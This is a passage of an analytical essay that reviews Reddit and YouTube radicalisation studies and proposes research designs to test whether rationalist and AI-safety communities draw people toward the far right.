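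In *The Peripatetic Hater*, Hickey, Fessler and colleagues (2024) examined whether people who join one kind of hateful subreddit, such as a misogynistic one, soon join another kind, such as a racist one. They compared each person with a more carefully chosen counterpart, using data from 168 subreddits and about 4.2 million users.

Researchers trained a language model on 50,000 posts that people had labelled for hate speech, then used it to estimate which groups each subreddit attacked. They used these estimates to sort the subreddits into eight categories, including racist, misogynistic, xenophobic and antisemitic. To check the model, three people read posts from 25 of the subreddits, but they often disagreed. Their agreement score was 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

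For each newcomer to a hateful subreddit, the team found a counterpart who had not posted there. The two accounts were similar in age, number of posts and comments, total upvotes, and activity in the ordinary subreddits that the hateful forum's users liked best. On average, the newcomers were about twice as likely as their counterparts to post in a different category of hateful subreddit within six weeks.

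Matching removes some of the selection effect by comparing people who already used the same parts of Reddit. But two people can both post about video games and programming while only one of them hates immigrants. Posts from the first three days in the original forum suggest that such differences existed early on. People who later moved to another category already used more of its vocabulary than those who stayed. They may have held those views all along, or read the second forum before posting in it. Hickey and colleagues found no conclusive evidence of what caused the change.

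They also tried to predict who would move, using what people wrote and the comments they replied to. Given one user who later posted in a certain category and one who didn't, their best model ranked the right one higher 61% to 68% of the time, depending on the category, compared with 50% for guessing. So most of what determines who moves is missing from users' early posts, and a moderator using this method to identify future racists would wrongly accuse many people.

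Everyone in the study had already joined a forum that the team classed as hateful. The results are therefore about people changing or adding targets. They don't show how anyone first came to such a forum, which is what critics' allegations about the rationalists concern.

Large political shifts by individual users were rare across Reddit. Waller and Anderson compared where people posted about politics in months a year apart. Before 2016, between 1.9% and 3.3% of users had moved substantially towards the far left or far right of their scale, and the share peaked at 11.3% in November 2016. Reddit became much more polarised that year, entirely because of activity on the right, but new and newly political users accounted for a disproportionate part of the change. A forum can likewise move to the right because of who joins it, without its older members changing their politics.

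These findings are compatible with the higher rates in the other studies, because the measures differ. Someone who writes 50 comments on a centrist forum and one on an alt-right forum has hardly moved on Waller and Anderson's scale, but would apparently count as having gone to the alt-right in Mamié and colleagues' study.

Waller and Anderson also tested for hidden gateways, meaning communities that are not about politics but have strongly partisan users. At most 27% of the people active in openly partisan communities had posted in a right-wing hidden gateway in an earlier month, so no more than that could have come through one. This test would probably miss a rationalist gateway, because it covers only communities whose users lean heavily to one side, and the surveys suggest that rationalist forums lean moderately left.

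### What comments leave out

These studies observe people who comment, and most readers of a blog or forum never do. Ribeiro and colleagues argue that commenters are worth studying because alt-right channels attracted so many comments, nearly one for every five views by 2018. On Astral Codex Ten, however, the comment section made readers' views on crime look much harsher to Scott Alexander than his survey did. Measuring overlap among commenters might exaggerate the far right's share of such an audience, or miss readers who leave for the far right without ever having posted.

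Accounts are also an imperfect stand-in for people. Waller and Anderson warn that "throwaway" accounts could distort their results if many people use them for fringe or controversial forums. Someone who posts on LessWrong under a real name has a particularly good reason to use another name on a white-nationalist board. Reddit also hides who wrote deleted comments, which made up about 11% of the political comments in Waller and Anderson's data. Both problems make the overlap look smaller than it is.

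The labels are also open to dispute, and for rationalists a single label could decide the result. If researchers classed r/TheMotte as far-right, thousands of people would seem to have joined the far right within weeks of the culture-war thread's move there in 2019, although they were having the same arguments with the same people; if it were classed as rationalist, none of them would seem to have moved. Mamié and colleagues' method of finding alt-right forums through complaints by their opponents could easily lead researchers to class r/TheMotte as far-right.

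Posting on a far-right forum does not prove conversion. Ribeiro and colleagues checked a random sample of 900 comments, 300 from each political group, and found only five that criticised the video, so a comment on those channels usually meant approval. Hickey and colleagues did not separate supporters from people who came to argue. This problem would be worse for members of rationalist forums, who pride themselves on engaging with opponents, because someone who spent a year rebutting neoreactionaries on their own subreddit would look the same in the data as a recruit.

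In *PATHWAYS TO RADICALISM*, Zulli, Mann and colleagues (2023) interviewed Redditors who had become active on more extreme subreddits. The interviewees said that other people's beliefs had changed but their own had not, and some considered taking part necessary to prevent radicalisation. People are poor judges of how far their own views have moved, so these accounts do not settle whether the interviewees' beliefs had changed. But they do mean that researchers need to read users' comments as well as count them.

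*Unsorted Significance* (Mann, Zulli and colleagues, 2023) identified three motives for first joining fringe political communities: "political unsorting of the self, political exceptionalism, and virtuous participation". Hickey and colleagues interpret this to mean that many of these people were tired of a polarised political landscape and wanted beliefs outside the mainstream. Many rationalists would recognise that wish in themselves, and someone who has it might try both a rationalist forum and a neoreactionary one without the first leading to the second.

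The migration studies also mostly count movement in one direction. Ribeiro and colleagues followed people from milder channels to the alt-right but did not report how many alt-right commenters later moved the other way. In Mamié and colleagues' data, 17 of the 72 people active in MGTOW subreddits in 2012 were also active in alt-right ones. They take this as a sign that members of the alt-right helped found the MGTOW community. A study with data starting in 2016 would have missed this early overlap and recorded only people moving from MGTOW to the alt-right.

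Suppose that 150 of the 400 shared users in the invented example started on the reasoning forum and 250 started on the far-right one. A study that followed only users who started on the reasoning forum would find the 150 who went on to the far-right forum. It would miss the 250 who moved the other way, and it would not show whether they stayed on the far right, gave it up or brought friends.

Some people also leave rationalist forums for the left. In *Where did this sub come from?*, one user of SneerClub, a forum that mocks rationalists, thought it was attracting "more and more ex-Slatestarcodex fans", and another noticed a high concentration of Marxists, but nobody counted either group. If a study found that 1% of r/slatestarcodex's users later joined a far-right forum and 3% joined SneerClub, it would be as good evidence for a pipeline to the left as for one to the far right.

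### Studying the rationalist forums

Researchers could apply these methods to rationalists fairly easily, at least on Reddit. A LessWrong wiki page lists the main rationalist subreddits, such as r/LessWrong, r/slatestarcodex and r/rational, along with critics' forums such as SneerClub. Researchers would have to add r/TheMotte, which the page leaves out, and analyze it separately. They should also separate the old culture-war thread from the rest of r/slatestarcodex. To learn anything about the AI-safety community, they would also need to include forums on that subject, such as r/ControlProblem, and report those results separately.

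*The Reddit Politosphere*, by Hofmann, Schütze and Pierrehumbert, provides part of the groundwork for measuring shared audiences. It collects comments from 605 political subreddits between 2008 and 2019. For each year, it links pairs of subreddits that shared more users than their sizes would explain, counting only people with at least ten comments in both. This threshold excludes most passers-by, and the yearly networks would show whether an overlap was growing. *Polarization and echo chambers in Reddit’s political discourse* (2025), a study of the 2016 election, also uses statistical tests to group subreddits by their contributors. But *The Reddit Politosphere* includes a subreddit only if software classified at least two-thirds of its comments in some year as political, so a general forum like r/slatestarcodex may not have qualified, and researchers would probably have to add it themselves.

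Researchers would then need to label the far-right forums before looking at any results, with separate categories for neoreaction, white nationalism and the alt-lite. The labellers should not know which forums share users with the rationalists. If they disagreed about a forum, as they surely would about r/TheMotte, the researchers could publish the results under each label.

A study could follow people who had written at least ten comments on a rationalist forum and none on a far-right one. It would match each of them with someone who joined a forum about programming, philosophy or economics in the same month and had an account of similar age and similar earlier activity, as in Hickey and colleagues' study. It should also match them on political posts from before that month, because someone who was already complaining about democracy is a poor comparison for someone who only discussed statistics.

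The researchers would then look for both groups on the far-right forums over several years and read a sample of their posts to separate converts from critics. They would also follow people who started on the far right and later joined a rationalist forum, to see whether rebuttal draws anyone away from it.

The study would need many participants because people rarely join the far right. Suppose it followed 10,000 rationalist users and 10,000 counterparts, and 60 of the first group and 30 of the second joined the far right. A gap at least that large would arise by chance less than once in 400 tries. If the numbers were 6 and 3, the rationalists' rate would still be twice as high, but a gap at least that large would arise by chance about half the time. Small forums for AI-safety researchers might never have enough users to give a clear answer.

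Reddit data would also be incomplete. LessWrong and The Motte have their own sites, neoreactionaries wrote mainly on blogs, and Reddit has banned many alt-right forums, whose users then scattered. Following people across sites means matching usernames, which works only for those who kept the same one. It also raises a serious privacy problem, since a wrong match could label someone as a white nationalist. Researchers could reduce that risk by replacing usernames with random codes, as Hofmann and colleagues did, and publishing only totals.

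## Studies that test for cause

Even a complete record of who moved between two forums can look like evidence of recruitment when nobody has influenced anybody. In an invented population of 100,000, one person in ten is contrarian, meaning that they enjoy opinions most people reject. Forum A is about reasoning and forum B is far-right. Among contrarians, 10% join A and 5% join B, while among everyone else, 1% join A and 0.1% join B. Belonging to one forum has no effect on whether a person joins the other.

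| | People | In A | In B | In both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrarians | 10,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 50 |
| Everyone else | 90,000 | 900 | 90 | about 1 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,900 | 590 | about 51 |

Of A's 1,900 members, 51 (2.7%) are also in B, the far-right forum. Of the 98,100 people outside A, 539 (0.55%) are in B. A's members are about five times as likely to be in B, but closing A would not have kept anyone out of B. The gap exists because more than half of A's members are contrarians, compared with 9% of the people outside it. Among contrarians, 5% join B whether or not they belong to A.

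If A influenced its contrarian members so that 10% of them joined B instead of 5%, about 101 of A's members would be in B, 50 of them because of A. Those 50 might describe their past exactly as the 51 who would have joined anyway do. A study of cause has to count only those who joined because of A.

To rule out a selection effect, researchers need to compare contrarians with other contrarians. Websites don't record who is a contrarian, so researchers have to rely on signs, such as a history of arguing about politics. If neither forum influenced anyone, and 80% of contrarians had such a history compared with 20% of everyone else, matching people on it would reduce the fivefold gap in the original population only to a threefold one. A gap that remains after matching can therefore still be a selection effect. Hickey and colleagues, who matched their Reddit users, accept that they cannot tell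 whether one hateful forum leads to the next.

Random assignment solves the problem, because chance puts about as many contrarians in each group. Researchers can rarely assign people to forums, so most have looked for substitutes. Their studies cover American YouTube viewers and Reddit users, and none reports results for rationalists or AI-safety researchers.

### What viewers brought with them

If a website changes people's politics, their interest in far-right material should start there rather than already be visible elsewhere. *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2020) compared these explanations using desktop browsing records of 309,813 Americans from 2016 to 2019. The study sorted 974 political channels into six types, including an "anti-woke" type that combined the intellectual dark web with other channels opposed to social-justice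 campaigns. It then grouped viewers each month by the type of political channel they mostly watched.

Each month, about 2% of the anti-woke audience moved to the far-right group, while 6% of the far-right audience moved to the anti-woke one. People who left the anti-woke group were more likely to go to the left, the centre or the mainstream right than to the far right. Hosseinmardi and colleagues concluded that the evidence did not support the idea of a gateway.

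Those percentages are less reassuring than they look. The two audiences began at roughly equal size, but the anti-woke one grew considerably. If it were three times the size of the far-right audience, 2% of it would be as many people as 6% of the far-right audience. The monthly rate also compounds. If everyone who stayed in the anti-woke audience had a 2% chance of moving to the far-right one each month, more than a fifth would move within a year. The true figure is probably lower, because some people must have gone back and forth.

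The browsing records outside YouTube are better evidence of selection. The anti-woke audience was 2.2 times as likely as the average YouTube user to visit far-right news sites, and the far-right audience was three times as likely. Only 36% of visits to far-right videos came straight after another YouTube video. Far-right videos were also no more common late in a long session, when viewers had seen more recommendations. One would expect these patterns if people's tastes were formed before they came to YouTube. But someone whose politics had changed because of a podcast would also start visiting far-right news sites, and the browsing records don't measure anyone's beliefs.

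The result seems to clash with the migration study by Ribeiro and colleagues, in which about 12% of the people still commenting had gone from milder channels to alt-right ones within a year. Part of the disagreement comes from how the two studies counted people. Someone who watched 20 hours of Joe Rogan and one hour of a white nationalist, and commented on both, would count as having moved to the alt-right in Ribeiro's study but as part of the anti-woke audience in Hosseinmardi's. Commenters are also more engaged than ordinary viewers. Both findings could be true if many people sample the far right but few make it their main source of political videos.

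Survey answers can provide information that browsing records lack. For *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels* (2022), Chen, Nyhan and colleagues recorded the browsing of 1,181 Americans in the second half of 2020. Most of them had answered survey questions about race and sex in 2018. The study's "alternative" channels included Joe Rogan and the intellectual dark web, and its "extremist" channels included the former Klan leader David Duke.

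Only 6% of participants watched any extremist video, and 0.6% of participants accounted for 80% of the time spent on such videos. The best predictor of viewing was "hostile sexism" in 2018, measured by how far people agreed, for example, that women who lose to men in a fair competition typically complain of discrimination. The model predicted five seconds a week of extremist videos for a person with the lowest score and 51 minutes for a person with the highest. Racial resentment predicted viewing only when the model did not include hostile sexism. The two attitudes were so closely correlated (0.84) that it is hard to say which mattered.

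A shared trait could also explain the movement that Mamié and colleagues found from anti-feminist communities to the alt-right. Hostility to women could draw the same men to both, as contrarianism does in the invented population, without one community recruiting for the other.

The 2018 answers came before the viewing in 2020, but a man who scored high on hostile sexism in 2018 might already have been watching extremist channels since 2015. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that YouTube may have radicalised susceptible people before it changed its recommendations in 2019.

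They also counted "rabbit holes", strictly defined as cases where a viewer followed a recommendation to a more extreme type of channel and did not already subscribe to any channel of that type. About 3% of participants did this at least once, and 1% ended up at an extremist video. One percent of American adults is more than two million people, but the count shows only that participants clicked, not that their views changed.

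More recent work measures change directly. In *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics*, Chandio and Nithyanand (2026) surveyed 1,100 Americans in August 2021 and again a year later, and obtained their YouTube histories for the months between. They asked how far people would support groups that broke the law or used violence for a cause they believed in, on subjects such as race, abortion and vaccines. Among those who had watched enough videos to analyse, 52 had become markedly more extreme and 286 had stayed about the same.

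The videos watched by the 52 contained 6.8% more angry language and 13% more language of grievance. But anger and grievance in their viewing fell over the year, while anger rose in the viewing of the people who did not change. This is the opposite of what one would expect if angry videos were steadily pushing people to extremes. The 52 mostly favoured news channels, from MSNBC and CNN to Fox and Ben Shapiro. An environmentalist who came to accept sabotage would count as more extreme, just as a white nationalist would. Chandio and Nithyanand also tested whether changes in what channels published came before changes in what people watched. They often did, though for anger each seemed to influence the other. The researchers caution that this kind of test does not establish cause.

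### Taking the viewer out

A person's viewing history reflects both what YouTube offered and what the person chose. To separate the two, *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) used bots, automated accounts that copied real people's viewing. The study drew on 125 viewing histories, 93 from people whose news diet was mostly far-right and 32 from centrists. For each history, four bots watched the same 60 videos in the same order, so YouTube had the same information about all four.

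One bot then watched the next 60 videos the real person had watched. The others followed YouTube's suggestions. One took the top sidebar video each time, another a random sidebar video, and a third a random homepage video. On average, the bots that followed YouTube's suggestions watched less partisan videos than the bot that followed the person. The gap was widest for the heaviest viewers of far-right news.

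In another experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to moderate news. Far-right suggestions almost disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos but lasted longer on the homepage, especially for bots with a long far-right history.

Manoel Horta Ribeiro, who led the migration study, also worked on the bot study. *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content* (Brown, 2024) quotes a post in which he wrote: "If you randomly follow the algorithm, you probably would consume less radical content". This is compatible with his earlier work. People can move from milder channels to harsher ones without the algorithm taking them there, and his migration data came from before YouTube's 2019 changes, whereas the bots copied viewing histories from 2021 and 2022. The activist who blamed autoplay for showing him a British National Party video may have been right about YouTube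 at the time.

The bots also chose suggestions at random, unlike real viewers. If one of 30 suggestions is from a white nationalist, a bot will nearly always pick something else, while a curious viewer might choose it at once. Because bots have no opinions to change, the experiment tests what YouTube recommends and doesn't measure whether the videos persuade people.

### Randomly chosen recommendations

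Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, tested persuasion in four experiments with 8,883 Americans. They built a site that looked like YouTube and used real videos about gun control or the minimum wage. In three of the experiments, participants watched a starting video and then chose what to watch next from a list of four. Some got balanced lists, with two videos on each side of the issue. Others got slanted lists, with three videos that agreed with the one they had just seen and one that disagreed.

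The slanted lists changed what people watched. Compared with balanced lists, they raised the share of liberal videos that liberals chose by 6 percentage points and lowered the share that conservatives chose by 12 points. People's opinions hardly changed. On Liu and colleagues' scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), the only clear shifts came in one of the experiments, where the slanted lists moved conservatives 0.03 to the right and moderates who had started with a conservative video 0.05 to the right.

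In the fourth experiment, people watched a fixed series of videos about the minimum wage that either stayed at one level or became steadily more extreme. The escalation made no detectable difference. Moderates' opinions did shift modestly depending on whether the series was liberal or conservative, so the videos' argument mattered more than their order. This gives some support to critics of the rationalists, who object to what people read on the blogs.

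The experiments are the best evidence here that recommendations do not radicalise large numbers of people quickly, but they provide little evidence about rare conversions. A blog that converted one reader in a hundred would be a serious matter, and the three experiments with lists would probably have missed an effect of that size. If one viewer in a hundred moved from one end of the scale to the other and nobody else moved, the average would change by 0.01, and these experiments could reliably detect only changes of at least 0.02 to 0.04.

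The average session also lasted only 23 minutes, and Liu and colleagues left out white nationalist videos because showing them to people would have raised serious ethical problems. They acknowledge that years of exposure might have an effect, and that exposure might affect a small, susceptible group.

### Replies from strangers

Influence between people is closer to what critics allege about the rationalists. In *Stranger Danger!*, Russo, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) examined what happened when members of the fringe forums r/Incels, r/GenderCritical (anti-transgender) and r/The_Donald (pro-Trump) replied to people elsewhere on Reddit.

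Russo and colleagues paired each person who got such a reply with someone who had commented in the same subreddit in the same week and got none. They used a language model to estimate each comment's chance of attracting a reply from a fringe member, given its text, the surrounding discussion and the writer's past activity, and paired people whose chances were nearly equal. They then checked who in the 82,725 pairs posted in the fringe forum within eight weeks.

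| Forum whose member replied | Extra chance of posting there within eight weeks |
|---|---|
| r/Incels | 4.2 percentage points |
| r/GenderCritical | 2.4 points |
| r/The_Donald | 2.2 points |
| r/climatechange | 0.5 points, not significant |
| r/leagueoflegends (a video game) | 0.5 points, not significant |
| r/NBA (basketball) | almost zero |

The ordinary forums are a check on the method. If it only picked out people who were about to join something, replies from basketball fans should have appeared to recruit people too.

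Other checks leave more room for doubt. Two comments can look alike to a language model and still differ, so Russo and colleagues repeated the analysis with 2,274 pairs whose comments contained only the same link. The effect across the three fringe forums fell to 1.3 points. They also calculated how large a hidden difference within a pair would have to be to overturn the result. For r/The_Donald, it would be enough for one member of the pair to be 1.65 times as likely as the other to get a reply, and for r/GenderCritical 1.35 times. For example, someone who had been quietly reading r/The_Donald for months might well write comments that its members liked to answer, and might have been about to post there anyway.

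It is also unclear why the newcomers posted. A single post counted as joining, and insulting replies "recruited" about 5 points more people than polite ones, so some people may have come only to continue the argument. Yet in left-leaning subreddits, where one would expect the most people to want an argument, replies from members of r/Incels and r/The_Donald made people less likely to post in those two forums. In right-leaning subreddits the recruiting effect was much larger, reaching about 15 points in some for r/Incels. Contact seems to recruit mainly people whose views are already fairly close to the forum's.

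Even if the estimates are correct, such replies account for only about 7% of newcomers to r/Incels, 3% to r/GenderCritical and 2% to r/The_Donald.

If Russo and colleagues are right, a polite forum should be a poor place for the far right to recruit, since insults worked better than courtesy. Sandifer's theory about the rationalists' mild prose implies the opposite. Researchers could test this on r/slatestarcodex by comparing users who got a reply from a regular of a neoreactionary forum with similar users who did not. The 1.3-percentage-point effect would be hard to detect there, since it would amount to a difference of only 13 people among 1,000 pairs.

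*The Radicalization Pipeline* (Bertani, Ratkiewicz and colleagues, November 2026) followed 195 committed users of r/Incels across the rest of Reddit. After they joined, software rated their posts and comments as more toxic than before, even in subreddits about work or entertainment, and a larger share of their activity went to forums about social issues.

Committed users of r/Incels had been more toxic than other Redditors before they joined, and a program could pick out future members from their earlier behaviour with high accuracy. So the forum attracted people who were already more toxic, and it may also have influenced them. But users counted as committed only if they commented in r/Incels in at least five different months, which excludes everyone who looked around, disliked it and left. Bertani and colleagues also did not match each user with a similar person who stayed away, so the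 rise in toxicity could have happened without the forum, for example after a bad year. Hate speech became more common in the users' posts but less common in their comments, which were about 19 times as numerous.

### An algorithm's effect and a community's effect

The YouTube studies suggest that the algorithm plays only a weak part in the most famous supposed pipeline to the far right. That is little evidence in the rationalists' defense, because hardly anyone reaches a neoreactionary blog from LessWrong through an automated recommendation. Readers go there because a friend recommends an essay, a commenter posts a link, or someone whose company they enjoy at a meetup holds antidemocratic views. The YouTube studies didn't test this kind of social influence, since the bots had no social ties and none of Liu's participants hoped to work for the people whose videos they watched.

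The YouTube findings make such routes more important. Chen and colleagues found that about 47% of visits to extremist videos came from outside YouTube, through search engines, email, social media and other sites. A person or a page, rather than the algorithm, often sent those viewers, and comment sections are one place where people leave links.

Liu and colleagues also measured opinions after a session shorter than a television programme, while a regular reader may follow and trust one blogger for ten years. *Understanding the Content, Context, and Impact of Far‐Right Extremist Propaganda Disseminated Online*, a plan for a systematic review, notes that researchers still disagree about how much online communication contributes to radicalisation. It lists the chance to belong among the things that attract people to extremist groups. Unlike a sidebar, a forum whose members share houses and hold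 parties can offer that chance.

This evidence doesn't settle whether the rationalist community leads people to the far right. Friends can discourage a person from extreme politics as well as encourage them, and Anissimov's friends apparently rejected his.

### Tests the rationalist forums would allow

None of the studies above tests the rationalist community, and neither its critics nor its defenders seem to have cited one that does. The community's history includes at least two natural experiments, events that changed what people were exposed to for reasons unrelated to their own politics.

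In February 2019 the culture-war thread moved from r/slatestarcodex to r/TheMotte. After that, newcomers to r/slatestarcodex were much less likely to encounter white nationalists. Researchers could compare all newcomers from the year before the move with all those from the year after, and see what share of each group posted on a far-right forum within twelve months of arriving. They would also need the same figures for newcomers to other forums, such as those on economics and programming, because far-right activity on Reddit was changing anyway.

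If the rate fell from 0.6% to 0.3% among the rationalist newcomers and from 0.4% to 0.3% among the others, the estimated effect of the move would be the difference between the two falls, 0.2 percentage points. But after the move, newcomers who wanted political arguments could go straight to r/TheMotte, so r/slatestarcodex would have attracted fewer contrarians and its rate would have fallen even if the thread had never converted anybody. Counting the newcomers to both forums together would largely avoid this problem.

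The closure of Slate Star Codex in June 2020 is a more dramatic test but probably a less useful one. Alexander took the blog down because of a newspaper article, so the timing had nothing to do with any change in his readers. While it was down, fewer of its readers should have turned up on far-right sites if the blog had been sending people to the far right, and more if it had been keeping them away.

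*Triggered* (2026) studies how 36 alt-right and misogynistic attacks affected online extremist groups over seven years. For each attack, the researchers estimated what the groups' activity would have been without it and compared that with their actual activity. The same method could work for the closure, using similar blogs that stayed open to help make the estimate.

But the summer of 2020 was a poor time for a natural experiment in politics. The pandemic and the protests over the killing of George Floyd were changing what people read, and Reddit banned r/The_Donald in the same month that the blog closed. The dispute with the New York Times may also have turned some readers against the press. The blog's subreddit stayed open, and Alexander was blogging again early the next year. If conversion takes years, as many activists say it does, a gap of several months would barely affect it.

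A panel of new readers would take longer but could show more. Researchers would find people who had just discovered the blog, match them with people of similar age, education and politics who had not, and ask both groups about race and democracy every year, including those who stopped reading. If opinions on a five-point scale typically changed by about a point in either direction, 1,000 people in each group would be enough to detect a difference of about an eighth of a point between the groups' average changes. The panel could also record browsing, as Chen's did, to identify the few who went much further than average.

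Matching would still miss some contrarians. Researchers could address this by inviting a random half of a large group to read the blog for a year. If 40% of the invited and 5% of the others became readers, the invitation would have caused 35% of the people who got it to read the blog. An average difference of 0.07 points between everyone invited and everyone else would then mean that reading had moved those people by an average of 0.2 points (0.07 ÷ 0.35). Detecting a difference as small as 0.07 points would take about 3,200 people in each group.

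Assigning people to online communities at random is ambitious, but researchers have done it. In *Disentangling participation in online political discussions with a collective field experiment*, they randomly assigned volunteers to six political subreddits created for the study, which ran for four weeks, and surveyed the volunteers before, during and after. They wanted to learn who speaks up in political discussions. The same design could test the rationalists' faith in open debate if some groups had a patient critic to answer bad arguments and others did not. An ethics committee would rightly object to planting white nationalists in the groups, though it might allow milder arguments against democracy.

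All these tests concern blogs and forums. The best opportunity to test AI safety itself is probably a training programme with more good applicants than places. The organisers could choose among the borderline applicants at random, and researchers could survey those accepted and those rejected before the programme and for several years afterwards. Both groups would already be interested in AI risk, so any later difference in their politics would come from the programme and the people they met through it. With 300 people in each group, such a study could detect an average shift of about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale, but not the conversion of one person in a hundred.
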